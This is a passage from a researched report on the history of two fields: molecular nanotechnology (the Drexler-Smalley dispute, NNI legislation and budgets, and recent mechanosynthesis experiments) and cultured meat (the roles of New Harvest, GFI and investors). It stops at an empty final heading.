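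The two men had by now narrowed their disagreement to how many useful reactions a machine can control by position alone, without a liquid. Experiments could test this, but neither man offered one that settled it. Drexler relied on calculations in his 1992 book *Nanosystems*, which he said had withstood a decade of scrutiny, but Jones (2011), in *What has nanotechnology taught us about contemporary technoscience?*, thought that others had largely left the details unexamined. Smalley treated Drexler's failure to provide a working strategy as a silent admission that the idea could not work. The project had never had serious funding, so this was a poor inference.

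Drexler's proposal had also changed since 1986. *Engines of Creation* described self-copying assemblers, whereas he was now defending a desktop factory with fixed machinery. Open Philanthropy's (2015) notes from a conversation with Drexler emphasize the differences between the capabilities described in his first book, in *Nanosystems* and by other enthusiasts. A good objection to one version may not apply to the others. However, critics of the older picture had not invented it, and Drexler's own 2001 article, *Machine-Phase Nanotechnology*, appeared under a magazine subtitle promising that "the tiniest robots" would transform society.

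Much of the quarrel was about danger. Smalley believed that talk of runaway machines threatened public support for the whole field. Drexler thought that false reassurance would bring a worse backlash later. He also turned Foresight's safety aim into an argument for going faster. Because molecular manufacturing could be abused, he argued, the United States and its allies had to research it vigorously, and he compared failing to develop it to unilateral disarmament.

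Kaplan and Radin (2011), in *Bounding an emerging technology*, examined the role of *Chemical & Engineering News* in the debate between Drexler and Smalley. They call such magazines "para-scientific" because they are closely tied to scientific journals but also address other readers. Drexler and Smalley each used the magazine to promote his own idea of nanotechnology. Its staff in turn used the two men to reduce a complicated set of uncertainties to two opposed views, which attracted an audience and influenced policy and research agendas. Baum's introduction, for example, reduced the debate to the yes-or-no question of whether assemblers were "physically possible".

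Richard Jones, for example, held a third position that a reader who knew only the two-sided debate might never hear of. In a 2010 comment on a post by the journalist Adam Keiper at The New Atlantis, he argued that molecular machines plainly exist in cells but work on principles quite different from those of cogs and conveyors, because physics in water at that scale is so unlike what we are used to. He thought Drexler was right that biology offers lessons but had drawn the wrong ones.

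Reactions to the feature were as divided as the feature itself. A Foresight Institute press release, *Smalley/Drexler debate MNT in C&E News cover story*, announced that Smalley had failed to defend national policy. The institute's *Drexler challenges opponents of nanotechnology* records that six months later Drexler wrote to the magazine that he knew of scientists who endorsed Smalley's conclusions, but of none who would endorse Smalley's argument that controlled synthesis needs water. Drexler was hardly neutral, but his letter is a fair warning against assuming that scientists who shared Smalley's conclusions about assemblers also accepted his reasons.

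### Whether anyone hijacked the field

Soon after the exchange, Drexler (2004) argued in *Nanotechnology: From Feynman to Funding* that the vision of machines building with atomic control had made "nanotechnology" a buzzword and set off a global race. In his account, specialists then broadened the definition to attach the vision's glamour to unrelated research. Once they had the money, leaders of this coalition feared that public concern would endanger it, and they tried to narrow the definition again to exclude the original vision. Drexler (2024) wrote more bluntly in *AI has unblocked progress toward advanced nanotechnology* that the term "got hijacked" to fund research into nanomaterials.

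A commentary in The New Atlantis (2004) similarly argued that politicians who talked about nanotechnology's industrial potential had molecular manufacturing in mind, not stain-free trousers. Keiper repeated the point in 2010 and added that none of the federal money had gone to Drexler's kind of nanotechnology.

Jones called this account "hugely misleading at almost every point". Feynman's talk, he wrote, was a loose set of ideas rather than a blueprint, and Drexler deserves more credit for originality than the account gives him. The research later called nanotechnology was also much older than the NNI. The Japanese engineer Norio Taniguchi coined the word in 1974 to describe very precise machining. Physicists were already studying electrons in tiny semiconductor structures, and chemists had long made fine powders and suspensions. A British government programme with nanotechnology in its title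 began in 1988.

In his 2011 essay, Jones argued that sharing a name helped two kinds of field. Some, such as the attempt to build circuits from single molecules, promised a lot but had few results, while others already sold products, such as improved lasers and pigments, that lacked glamour. Grouping them together made the promises believable and the existing products exciting. He also pointed to causes outside science, including governments' fear of losing a technological race and universities' growing interest in patents. Jones disclosed that he had worked in the field, advised a British funding agency and argued publicly against Drexler's ideas, and he described the essay as a personal view that did not rest on systematic study.

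He conceded, however, that Drexler had popularized the word, that new money gave existing fields a clear incentive to adopt it, and that leaving Drexler out of the history was a serious mistake. When he asked elsewhere whether scientists could plead innocence of the hype, a writer for the Foresight Institute compared them to a man who kills his parents and then asks the court to pity him as an orphan. The physicist quoted by Granqvist and Laurila remembered colleagues hyping "way beyond Drexler", which suggests that the comparison was fair.

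Some parts of the hijack story are better supported than others. The word never belonged wholly to Drexler, but scientists did adopt it for work they were already doing. They also excluded Drexler, and the timing fits the idea that scientists police who belongs to a field when there is money in it. Nobel laureates and future laureates spoke at Foresight's conferences before the NNI, and the harsh attacks came after it. But Joy's article appeared in the same year as the NNI, so fear of a public backlash could explain the timing nearly as well as competition for grants. Scientists had also dismissed Drexler's ideas, more quietly, long before there was much grant money to compete for.

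The weakest part of the case for diversion is the claim that the money would otherwise have gone to molecular manufacturing. In an open letter to the US president, Drexler wrote that interest in fashionable topics had diverted resources into short-term work, though he thought that work well worth doing. But the lobbyist whom Granqvist and Laurila interviewed wanted to rescue physics and chemistry in general. Without a broad definition of nanotechnology, there might have been no large programme, and so no money to divert. The case is stronger if legislators believed they were funding assemblers, and the debates behind the 2003 nanotechnology act are relevant to whether they did.

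Jones estimated that only a quarter to a third of the world's nanotechnology research took place in the United States, and he thought the quarrel over Drexler hardly mattered in China, Korea or Japan. Yet nobody in those countries built an assembler either. This counts against the idea that American chemists were the main obstacle, but not decisively, because the NNI prompted governments elsewhere to start their own programmes.

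### Whether molecular manufacturing would have worked

Document studies cannot show whether molecular manufacturing would have worked if someone had funded it. Researchers cannot study grant proposals that nobody wrote, and even if they had a
complete record of how scientists excluded Drexler, he could still have been wrong about the physics.

In 2006, the National Academy of Sciences committee declined to rely on Drexler's calculations and called for experiments instead. Keiper wrote in 2010 that the government had not funded even those. The best recent evidence comes from CBN Nano Technologies, an Ottawa company whose authors include Ralph Merkle and Robert Freitas. Merkle had testified alongside Smalley at a 1999 congressional hearing on nanotechnology.

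*Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM* (Cowie, Deimert and colleagues, 2026) describes placing pairs of carbon atoms on silicon by mechanical force. A scanning tunnelling microscope normally moves a sharp tip over a flat surface. The researchers instead moved a flat silicon chip over tall molecules standing on a surface, each carrying a pair of carbon atoms under a protective iodine atom. Hydrogen coated the chip except where they wanted carbon to go. They removed the iodine with a voltage, switched the voltage off and brought the chip closer in steps of 50 trillionths of a metre until a bond formed. When they pulled the chip back, the carbon pair usually stayed on it.

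The first placement succeeded in 184 of 197 attempts (93%), and later steps in more complicated structures succeeded 84% to 97% of the time. The team drew an X with nine pairs of carbon atoms and also attached new pairs to ones already in place. Smalley had asked whether Drexler really believed in enzyme-like chemistry of any complexity "with only dry surfaces and a vacuum". These reactions took place in a vacuum, without water or enzymes.

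A companion study gives some support to both Smalley and Drexler. Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, used the same kind of molecule on bare silicon, where it deposited carbon in only 107 of 197 attempts. It often pulled a silicon atom out of the surface instead, the sort of unwanted reaction Smalley predicted. The team then replaced the germanium atom that held the carbon pair with a carbon atom and shortened the molecule's legs. The new version removed silicon in all 163 attempts. Drexler had said a designer would change the molecule in this way until it produced the intended reaction.

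A molecular factory is still very far away. The researchers placed the carbon at 4 degrees above absolute zero and checked an image after each approach. In his letter to Smalley, Drexler described a million operations a second with the reliability of a computer's switches. At a 93% success rate per step, with no way to correct mistakes, a sequence of ten steps would succeed about 48% of the time (0.93^10) and a sequence of a hundred less than once in a thousand attempts. The list of reactions is also short. *Roadmap on Atomic-scale Semiconductor Devices* (2025) adds that builders would need to position molecules to within about a tenth of a nanometre in at least three directions, solve serious problems of power and control, and run enormous numbers of devices in parallel. Drexler now puts his hopes in protein design, the route he proposed in 1981, with the help of AI, and he too expects a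 long chain of developments before anyone has a factory.

In 2015 GiveWell could find no focused research effort towards the original goal. By 2026 the Canadian government and the Canadian Bank Note Company, a commercial firm, were paying for the Ottawa experiments, which had dozens of authors and studied the step that Smalley thought would almost never work. Nobody can say how much sooner these results would have come if the US government had paid for such experiments in 2000.

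## Nanotechnology in law, budgets and markets: what the money paid for

The US government spent about $40 billion on nanotechnology between 2001 and 2023, according to *National Nanotechnology Initiative at twenty years* (Roco, 2023). Mihail Roco is not a neutral source, because he designed the NNI as an official at the National Science Foundation (NSF) and presented it to the White House. But the programme's laws, hearings and budgets are public, so outsiders can check what its advocates promised and what Congress thought it was funding.

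### How officials won the programme

*Will Small be Beautiful?* (McCray 2005) traces the campaign for the NNI. Drexler reached Congress before Roco did. He told Al Gore's 1992 hearing on technologies for a sustainable world that building things molecule by molecule could raise living standards everywhere while using fewer resources. Gore was enthusiastic and already knew about Feynman's 1959 talk. McCray thinks Drexler and his allies helped mainstream researchers by bringing the subject to politicians' attention.

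Roco, a mechanical engineer, joined the NSF in 1990 and soon helped start a programme on very small particles with about $3 million. He wanted a national effort free of exaggerated claims, and the timing was good. With the Cold War over, scientists could no longer justify basic research by citing the Soviet Union, and politicians worried about economic competition instead. Japan's trade ministry had pledged $225 million for nanotechnology in 1991. At a workshop in 1997, Roco and two colleagues put US federal spending at $115 million a year and warned that Japan and Europe already had comprehensive programmes. One of the organisers, Evelyn Hu, later told McCray that some scientists were uncomfortable because Roco seemed to have already decided that the United States was behind.

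In March 1999 Roco asked the White House for about $500 million. He defined nanotechnology as work at 1 to 100 nanometres, which covered a lot of research that a dozen agencies were already funding.

The campaign soon included exaggeration. In April 1998 Neal Lane, President Clinton's science adviser, had told a House subcommittee to expect manufactured objects that could repair themselves, an idea that McCray says came straight from Drexler. Science managers later forecast a world market of $1 trillion by 2015 and some two million workers to supply it.

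Members of Congress also heard more practical arguments. Smalley told a House hearing in June 1999 that nanotechnology was "intrinsically small science", so the money would go to individual researchers rather than one or two giant laboratories. The Republican senator Trent Lott hoped for research facilities in states that received little federal research money, like his own Mississippi. A participant told McCray that vocal support from industry, especially semiconductor companies, was a "critical factor" in the summer of 2000. Smalley, Lott and the chip companies could all get what they wanted even if nobody built an assembler. McCray found no direct evidence that Bill Joy's warning about runaway machines affected the debate that summer. Congress approved about $465 million, 72% more than the year before.

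### How Congress changed the question

In April 2003 Christine Peterson of the Foresight Institute suggested to the House Science Committee that technical experts study what nanotechnology could feasibly do. The committee's bill, the *Nanotechnology Research and Development Act of 2003*, required the National Academy of Sciences to conduct a "study on molecular manufacturing". The academy had to examine the state of the technology, the main barriers and any relevant research, and seek a consensus on whether molecular manufacturing was feasible. If it was, the academy also had to estimate when it might work commercially and recommend a research agenda.

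The House passed the bill in May by 405 votes to 19, according to a summary by the National Institutes of Health. The American Institute of Physics report *House Passes Nanotechnology Bill* (2003) described almost universal support for the field and a debate mainly about its possible effects on society.

President Bush signed a different text on 3 December. The *21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act* (2003) has one sentence on feasibility. It concerns "molecular self-assembly", in which molecules arrange themselves without a machine to place them, as soap molecules do in the skin of a bubble. Chemists already knew that this worked. The Act also dropped the list of barriers, the timetable and the research agenda.

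Mark Modzelewski spoke for the NanoBusiness Alliance, a trade association founded in 2001 that had strongly backed the bill. In a USNews.com interview reproduced in the Foresight Institute's *NanoBusiness Alliance spokesman attacks MNT*, he agreed that scientists already knew self-assembly was possible and said the study would look at how far it could go. He conceded that the study might touch on molecular manufacturing, but added, "knowing the parties influencing the study, I doubt it." He said neither legitimate scientists nor Congress had any interest in "playing with Drexler's futuristic sci-fi notions".

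Modzelewski's remarks are good evidence that the Alliance understood and welcomed the change, but not that the Alliance wrote it. The journalist who interviewed him, James Pethokoukis, suspected that someone had cleverly replaced the word "replication" with "assembly". That substitution can't fully explain the change, because the Act also orders a study of responsible development that covers "self-replicating nanoscale machines or devices" and their release into the environment. The term "molecular manufacturing" disappeared from both studies. Congress no longer asked whether Drexler's machines could work, but it still wanted to know how to guard against them.

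The printed exchange between Drexler and Smalley cannot have caused the change either, because it appeared on 1 December and both houses of Congress had passed the final text by 20 November. Smalley's earlier criticisms may well have had some influence.

Judging by the two texts, most legislators probably did not think they were paying for assemblers, at least in 2003. The House committee treated the feasibility of molecular manufacturing as an open question, and its bill authorised the money without waiting for an answer. Some supporters of the original idea still felt cheated. Nanotechnology Now's web page *Molecular Nanotechnology* (2003) urged readers to ask their representatives for a proper feasibility study, and warned that without one the technology might take the country by surprise.

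### What the 2006 review concluded

The National Research Council, the academy's research arm, took its statement of task from the Act, but its committee interpreted the sentence on self-assembly broadly. In its 2006 review, *A Matter of Size*, the committee judged self-assembly feasible for simple materials and devices but unlikely to produce complicated ones by itself, because the chance of an error grows with the number of parts.

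The committee then considered Drexler's alternative, which it called site-specific chemistry for large-scale manufacturing. It would not rely on Drexler's calculations because it thought nobody could yet predict which reactions such a system could carry out, how fast it would run or how often it would make mistakes. The best way to develop such a system was also uncertain. The committee called for experiments and wanted the money to go to researchers who could link their results to the theory.

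Modzelewski was therefore wrong to expect the study to ignore molecular manufacturing. The House wording might not have produced a much firmer conclusion, since it required a consensus only "insofar as possible". But it would have made the committee list the barriers and review the relevant research, giving a sympathetic agency a starting point. As it was, the committee could only recommend experiments, and no agency had to pay for them.

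### What the budgets count

The NNI has no central fund. Its official spending total is the sum of what each agency reports spending on nanotechnology, as the National Science and Technology Council's *National Nanotechnology Initiative Supplement to the President's 2026 Budget* (2026) explains. An agency can therefore raise the total by counting research it was funding anyway.

The first NNI budget was $464 million, but only $194 million of that was an increase, because agencies were already spending $270 million in 2000. The NSF, for instance, had funded a shared laboratory for making tiny structures at Cornell University since 1978. But these older programmes explain only a small part of the later spending. At $270 million a year, they would have cost $6.2 billion from 2001 to 2023, or about 16% of Roco's $40 billion.

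It is harder to know how much of the newer research would have gone ahead under another name. In 2021 the NSF planned to spend about $425 million on new nanotechnology awards but spent about $620 million, because nanotechnology projects also won money from its other programmes. NASA's recent figures include work it did not report in earlier years. The pandemic had the largest effect on the totals. Roco nearly doubles the 2021 total by adding about $1.7 billion of emergency money for COVID-19 vaccines and tests, which the government's chart leaves out.

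| Fiscal year | Federal nanotechnology funding | Kind of figure | "Responsible development" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | $270 million | Before the NNI | No comparable figure |
| 2001 | $464 million | First NNI budget | No comparable figure |
| 2010 | About $1.9 billion | Total | No comparable figure |
| 2021 | $2.07 billion | Without COVID-19 money | No comparable figure |
| 2024 | $2.25 billion | Actual | $53.9 million (2.4%) |
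| 2025 | $2.12 billion | Estimate | $49.1 million (2.3%) |
| 2026 | $1.45 billion | President's request | $15.5 million (1.1%) |

The figures up to 2021 come from Roco and the later ones from the National Science and Technology Council, which puts the cumulative total at nearly $47 billion, including the 2026 request.

The last column is the nearest current measure of spending on environmental, health and safety research. Older budgets had a separate category for that research, so a long-run comparison would be misleading. But safety research seems to have had a small share from early on. The 2003 Act authorised about $3.7 billion for five agencies over four years, with less than 1% for the Environmental Protection Agency. Other agencies also study safety, and in 2024 the NIH reported the most spending on responsible development, at $19.1 million.

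The 2026 budget request would cut funding for responsible development by 68% from the 2025 estimate, compared with 32% for the whole programme. It includes no nanotechnology funding for the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health, which studies dangers to workers. The institute spent $10.5 million on nanotechnology in 2024, all of it classed as responsible development. The NSF's nanotechnology budget would fall by two thirds, while the military's would rise by 9% to $394 million.

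Congress does not have to follow the request, and for 2026 it gave at least some of the agencies involved more than requested. Budget slides from NIST (2026), the government's measurement institute, list $843.9 million for its research, against $707.2 million requested. Widder (2026), in *IMHO*, found that the NSF's research account was the same size in 2026 as in 2024, although its engineering directorate had lost 17%. Spending on nanotechnology in 2026 will probably exceed $1.45 billion, but may still be below the "all-time record" of $2.2 billion that the *NNI Supplement to the President's 2025 Budget* announced.

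The programme's legal position is also weaker than it was. The Act's funding authorisations ran only through 2008, though many of its other provisions have no end date, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The National Nanotechnology Initiative*. The National Academies' *Quadrennial Review of the National Nanotechnology Initiative* (2025) considered whether the NNI should continue and recommended that Congress renew it as the National Nanotechnology Infrastructure, with a focus on shared laboratories and equipment. The NSF is already moving that way. In February 2026 it announced up to $100 million for as many as 16 open facilities for quantum and nanoscale work, according to Bergeson & Campbell's *NSF Will Establish National Quantum and Nanotechnology Research Infrastructure* (2026).

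### Investors and the trillion-dollar market

Private investors had a harder time with nanotechnology than its supporters in government had suggested. Nanosys, a Californian start-up with a large collection of patents, applied in April 2004 to sell shares to the public. It was losing money and was years away from selling products in volume. Many people in the business saw the offering as a test of the whole sector, but Nanosys withdrew it in August and blamed market conditions. The company eventually used its technology to make quantum dots, tiny crystals that improve the colours of television screens, a product unrelated to molecular factories.

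Venture capital was never the main source of money for nanotechnology. By Roco's figures, it reached about $1.4 billion worldwide in 2008, while governments and companies together spent about $15 billion on research and development. Established companies were a larger source than venture capital, and in 2006 private research spending in the United States overtook public spending.

The trillion-dollar forecast helped sell the programme to politicians and investors. It referred to yearly revenue by 2015, but retellings could make it more optimistic. When the House voted in May 2003, Route Fifty's *House passes nanotech R&D act* (2003) reported that the NSF expected a trillion-dollar market "within a decade", which meant by 2013.

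Roco says the forecast came true in 2013, two years early. His figure covers products that need nanotechnology to be competitive, and it counts the full price of a device, not just the value of its nanoscale parts. It includes most computer chips, for example, because their features are now smaller than 100 nanometres. Chip makers had been shrinking circuits for decades before the NNI and had good reason to continue. Public research may have helped them, but their sales don't measure how much.

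Roco's estimates also grow at odd rates. They rise by about 27% a year from 2000 to 2010, by more than 50% a year from 2010 to 2013, when they reach $1.19 trillion, and by only 14% a year from 2013 to 2020. New products could explain the jump after 2010, but so could a change in what the surveys counted.

Roco estimates that there were 2.38 million workers in 2013, above the forecast of two million. But that number is calculated from revenue, assuming one worker for every $500,000, so it doesn't confirm the jobs forecast independently of the revenue estimate.

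### Who took the field over

The dates show that scientists and officials took over nanotechnology before venture investors arrived in large numbers. The scientists and officials had won a national programme by 2000. The NanoBusiness Alliance formed the following year and later supported the 2003 Act. Commercial interests had influenced the programme earlier, though, through lobbying by semiconductor companies and officials who promised Congress new industries. After leaving the government, Lane told people that the NNI was more a technology policy than a science policy.

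The founders' technical goal fared differently from their safety goal. Agencies never started a molecular-manufacturing programme. The Act dropped the study that might have led to one, and the 2006 committee's call for experiments did not make up for the loss. But the goal may have been out of reach at the time, however Congress had worded the study.

Foresight's concern about safety was written into law, but most of the research that followed was about toxic particles rather than runaway machines. Roco counts 1,185 papers on nanoparticle toxicity by US-affiliated authors in 2020, the highest annual number so far, and 1,002 in 2022.

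That change of priorities was reasonable, since factories were already making nanoparticles and nobody had built a self-copying machine. Workers who handle nanoparticles have probably gained more from it than they would have from studies of gray goo. But toxicologists can't tell a government how to control a molecular factory, and if the Ottawa experiments ever lead to one, governments will have little of the safety research Foresight wanted.

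## Cultured meat as seen by researchers who followed it

Much of what outsiders know about how the cultured meat field changed comes from Stephens, Sexton and Driessen, three social scientists who went to its meetings and interviewed its members. Their paper *Making Sense of Making Meat* (2019) divides the field's first twenty years into two overlapping waves. University scientists led the field until about 2013, when Mark Post presented his hamburger. After that, start-ups and their investors became increasingly influential.

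Neil Stephens had followed the field since 2008, attended most of its major events and interviewed 42 people who worked in it between 2010 and 2013. Alexandra Sexton began in 2013, concentrated on the San Francisco Bay Area and interviewed 30 people between 2014 and 2018. Clemens Driessen had watched public and academic events since 2008, mainly in the Netherlands. To protect their interviewees, the three kept their transcripts from one another and compared what they had learned without naming anyone. They say their article is not a history. Their editor at the journal, Liz Specht, worked for the Good Food Institute (GFI), one of the organisations they describe. They still criticise the promises made by GFI's side.

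### Scientists without a funder

Most of the early researchers worked in biomedical departments and treated cultured meat as a sideline. They paid for it from existing budgets or gave it to students as a project. Isha Datar, New Harvest's director, knew of tissue engineers quietly using medical grants for food research, according to Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Isha Datar, March 10, 2015 and July 24, 2015* (2015). The early researchers thought of their work as basic science that others would later turn into products.

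Governments in several countries turned down proposals for cultured meat research. Their agencies funded tissue engineering or food research, but not both. Stephens and colleagues suspect that officials also thought the idea was science fiction, but say they have no evidence for this. The main exception was the Dutch project that began in 2005. Its applicants spent four years looking for money before they got about €2 million from a small programme for sustainable food, because the usual Dutch funders of tissue engineering and food science were hesitant.

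People for the Ethical Treatment of Animals (PETA), a US campaign group, offered a $1 million prize instead. To win, an entrant had to make chicken that nobody could tell from real chicken and sell it at a competitive price in at least ten states by 30 June 2012 (*PETA offers $1 million for fake meat*, 2008). Scientists in the field found the prize a little gimmicky, since none of them was close to making meat of that quality or quantity, and they would have preferred a grant. PETA then funded a research post for one of them, Nicholas Genovese.

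PETA later moved the deadline to 4 March 2014, but nobody had won by then. PETA (2014) called the contest a success anyway, because it had started a debate and attracted investors, and said the money might go first to fighting laws against filming on farms. New Harvest thought $1 million was small compared with the cost of developing such a product but had generated good publicity. The conditions are still a useful test of the field because they specify a product, a price and a scale. The chicken that Upside Foods launched in California in 2026, which contains plant protein, would not have met them.

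### The hamburger and its donor

In 2011 Post told *The New Yorker* that scientists could already grow meat in a laboratory if somebody would pay for it. Within weeks, according to Stephens and colleagues, an anonymous donor offered the money. The donor was Sergey Brin. New Harvest dates the connection to 2010, when Brin's family foundation asked it which laboratories to support and it recommended Post's. Both accounts may be true, since the foundation could have received the recommendation in 2010 and acted on it in 2011, but they credit different people. If New Harvest's version is right, its most valuable contribution to the field may have been a referral that cost it almost nothing. Datar guessed that Brin gave about €1 million in all, several times the usual estimate of what the hamburger cost.

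Two volunteers ate the hamburger at a London press conference on 5 August 2013, which was streamed live online. Stephens and colleagues argue that eating it in public showed that cultured meat was real and was food. The event also gave the field a polished, confident style and a simple story, in which the product was ordinary meat that didn't come from a slaughtered animal. Earlier researchers had more readily admitted that they weren't sure whether they were making meat or something like it.

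### How the change showed

The field's early meetings were academic. After the Norwegian symposium of 2008, about 30 people met in Gothenburg in 2011, and many of them had never met colleagues from other countries before. In 2012 supporters organised panels at two large scientific conferences, in Vancouver and Vienna, to win recognition from other scientists. As far as Stephens and colleagues knew in 2019, nobody had organised a technical panel at a conference of that kind since. About 100 people met in Maastricht in October 2015 and discussed setting up an international society like those of other disciplines, but no such society seems to have been founded.

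New Harvest's conference in San Francisco in July 2016 looked quite different. Panels and on-stage interviews replaced research papers, and the design was conspicuously stylish. People in cultured meat were beginning to call it a "space", as start-up founders do, rather than a "field". New Harvest still supported universities and announced new university fellowships at the event. Stephens and colleagues treat the conference as the symbol of the change, although a nonprofit organized it rather than an investor.

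Accelerators did much to turn scientists into founders. An accelerator takes in a group of new companies for three or four months and gives them workspace, some money and introductions in exchange for shares. At the end, the founders pitch to investors. IndieBio, a San Francisco accelerator for biotechnology, looked for companies that made meat after it did well with one that made egg white without hens. It found Memphis Meats, now Upside Foods, which Genovese had started with the cardiologist Uma Valeti. The company later raised $17 million.

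The product's name changed along with the people who had to like it:

| Name | When it spread | Who favoured it | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| In vitro meat | By 2005 | University researchers | It was scientifically accurate |
| Cultured meat | 2011 to 2013 | Some researchers, then Post's team | It put fewer people off but still sounded scientific |
| Clean meat | From late 2016 | GFI and several start-ups | It recalled clean energy and did better in surveys of shoppers |
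| Cell-based meat | 2018 | Memphis Meats and other companies | Regulators and meat producers could accept it |

Meat producers disliked "clean meat" because it implied that theirs was dirty. By then Tyson and Cargill, two of the largest US meat companies, had invested in the start-ups, and GFI had begun to talk of "transforming" animal farming instead of "disrupting" it. Many of the scientists most attached to "in vitro" never adopted the newer names. They became less visible and some left the field, so the change in language partly reflected a change in membership.

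The reasons people gave for making cultured meat changed too. NASA's researchers had talked only about space travel. Later advocates stressed animal welfare, then the environment, and more recently human health and antibiotics. People in Silicon Valley told Sexton that global warming had once been the problem to mention to investors with a social mission, but that food security had replaced it. Start-ups also needed to stand out from each other, so one that made fish talked about overfishing and mercury, and one that made pork talked about antibiotics on pig farms. A new sales pitch shows whom a company's founders had to please, but it doesn't prove that the company has a new goal, especially when it is still trying to make the same product.

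Confidence grew much faster than output. Stephens and colleagues summarise the early scientists' private view as hopeful but willing to wait and see. By 2018 the usual message was that "this will definitely deliver benefits in multiple ways". In 2017 the company JUST promised to sell cultured meat before the end of 2018, but it missed the date and blamed slow regulators. Animal Charity Evaluators, which rates animal charities, recorded in 2016 that companies expected to match the price of organic grass-fed beef in three to five years, and that matching conventional meat would take closer to a decade. Ten years later, Upside claimed to match the price of premium organic chicken only.

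Stephens and colleagues insist that this transition was slow. They counted more university laboratory work on cultured meat in 2019 than in 2009, though the universities had less money and publicity than the start-ups.

### New Harvest starts companies and then stops

New Harvest's history does not fit neatly into either wave. Jason Matheny ran it on nights and weekends from 2004 to 2013, mostly trying to persuade officials and journalists to take the idea seriously. Then he hired Datar, who was 25, as its first employee on a salary of $30,000. In 2014, members of New Harvest's Facebook group came to her with plans to make milk and egg white without animals.

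Datar assembled the founding teams and helped them get into accelerators. New Harvest invested no cash but kept some shares as a co-founder. The milk company, now Perfect Day, started with $30,000 from an accelerator in April 2014 and had $2 million from a venture capital firm by September. The egg company, now The Every Company, got $50,000 from IndieBio in 2015 and raised $1.7 million within months. Both companies used yeast to produce the proteins, which is much easier than making meat because milk and egg white contain no tissue.

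Investors entered a field that its nonprofit founder, New Harvest, also wanted to commercialize. Datar told Open Philanthropy in 2015 that New Harvest wanted to start an industry that would make animal farming obsolete, and that companies were part of the plan. New Harvest stopped founding companies soon afterwards because others were now doing so. Datar thought a nonprofit was more useful for training scientists and paying for research that every company could use.

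Between 2015 and April 2022, New Harvest awarded $3.2 million in research money through 46 grants to 31 universities, and spent about another $3 million on staff and related programmes. Advisers had warned that it was too poor to fund such expensive science. It responded by making each grant just large enough to pay for the data a researcher needed to win a bigger one elsewhere.

Many of the scientists New Harvest trained went to work in industry. In *Rethinking our grant programs*, it proudly described grantees who had become founders and scientific leaders at companies. It closed its fellowships and seed grants to new applicants in the same announcement and called public research "a terribly neglected aspect" of the field. The grants had built up the companies, but there was still little research independent of industry.

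### The Good Food Institute's bet on companies

Bruce Friedrich had been behind PETA's chicken prize and had spent years trying to persuade people to stop eating animals. In Wiblin and Harris's (2018) interview, *Bruce Friedrich makes the case that inventing outstanding meat replacements...*, he said that about 2% of Americans were vegetarian or vegan, the same share as thirty years earlier. He concluded that most people choose food by price, taste and convenience, and that cultured meat would not become widespread until it cost less than farmed meat. On this view, an animal welfare nonprofit needs people who can pay for factories.

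The idea for GFI came from the leaders of another animal charity, Mercy For Animals, which set aside $540,000 in 2016 to help launch it. In *Proposal for Funding, Innovation Department*, Friedrich (2016) asked Open Philanthropy that August for up to $200,000 a year. GFI had a list of new companies it thought should exist, and it was recruiting scientists from medicine and other fields to start them. Its staff would help with business plans, regulation and the search for venture capital. Friedrich promised that funding two salaries and expenses would unleash "millions of dollars (and soon tens of millions)" to compete with animal products. According to the podcast Clearer Thinking, he also co-founded a venture capital firm, New Crop Capital.

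The failure of public funding was another reason to turn to investors, and Stephens and colleagues give it as the reason developers in general did so. Friedrich later told a podcast from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace that six years earlier no government had been funding the field. But GFI had never given up on governments. A second proposal from the same day, Friedrich's (2016) *Proposal for Funding, Science & Technology Department*, asked for money to help university scientists win public and foundation grants. He acknowledged that this was "money that would otherwise be spent on other projects".

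GFI called its approach "taking ethics off the table", meaning that neither shoppers nor investors would need to care about animals. The plan therefore depended on cheap meat being more profitable for companies than luxuries such as foie gras. Friedrich expected people to become more sympathetic to animals once they no longer ate them.

In a talk published as *From Agitator to Innovator* (2018), Friedrich took the interest of venture funds and meat companies as a sign that the technology would work. This was weak evidence, because venture investors expect many of their companies to fail, and Stephens and colleagues think the meat companies were largely monitoring a possible rival. Five years later Friedrich was less sure of the market. He said in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Does Alternative Meat Need Philanthropy to Take It Beyond?* (2023) that leaving the work to "the tender mercies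 of the private sector" would mean few products and a very long wait. By then GFI had given more than $13 million in research grants since 2019, about four times New Harvest's total, though its grants also covered plant-based food. Ricardo San Martin, whose Berkeley laboratory had received some of GFI's money, complained that GFI relied more on wishful thinking than on science.

### New Harvest's new mission and its shortage of money

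By late 2020, the wider field of animal products made without animals had nearly a hundred companies, which had attracted over $1 billion. This growth led New Harvest to adopt its new mission of maximising the field's positive impact. It hired a director of responsible research and brought together 87 people from 50 competing companies to write a public paper on the safety of cultured meat. The companies were evidently willing to cooperate when they all needed the same thing from regulators.

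Funding for this role was harder to find. On 1 June 2022 Datar warned supporters that New Harvest would run out of money on 31 October. An emergency meeting at its conference that month raised $1.3 million. According to New Harvest (2022), it cut its monthly spending from $201,209 to $118,500, parted with three employees and began to look for more government and foundation money, which would arrive more slowly but depend less on the markets. It also planned to sell some of its shares in the two companies it had helped to found.

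Datar told Southard (2022), in *Facing Budget Shortfall, New Harvest Seeks New Growth Model*, that New Harvest's "radically neutral position" made it hard to interest investors, who could not easily see a financial return. In the past, she said, a government would have paid for such an organisation. GFI's revenue in 2021 was almost $43 million, around eighteen times New Harvest's annual spending before the cuts. GFI worked on more products in more countries, so the two are not direct rivals, but donors clearly found it easier to support an organisation that promised to build an industry than one that wanted to watch over it.

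In July 2024, after months of visiting people in the field, Datar warned of lost mission and a "tragedy of the anti-commons". In *A Dispatch from the Field*, Datar (2024) complained that companies were working in isolation while food supplies were under threat, and called for "less private-sector solutionism". An undated newsletter describes a tension between the field's mission and "the market goals of venture capital investment", and in it Datar asked how the field could keep the aim of a sustainable, humane food system "front and center".

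Her worry about mission is easier to support than her worry about blocked research. The anniversary post doesn't name any project that stopped because somebody refused a licence, and companies can work in isolation just because they keep secrets. She welcomed the end of the boom ("My hope is high because the hype is low") and found good news on her travels. Tufts University, where New Harvest had funded six researchers, now had a hundred working on animal products made from cells, and the University of California, Davis, where it had funded two, had more than fifty.

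New Harvest did not share in that growth. In December 2024 it appealed for $310,000, and Datar (2024) told supporters in *We're Not Giving Up* that it "didn't come close" to that amount. From 2025 to 2030 it plans to promote responsible research mainly by bringing people together.

### What fieldwork can settle

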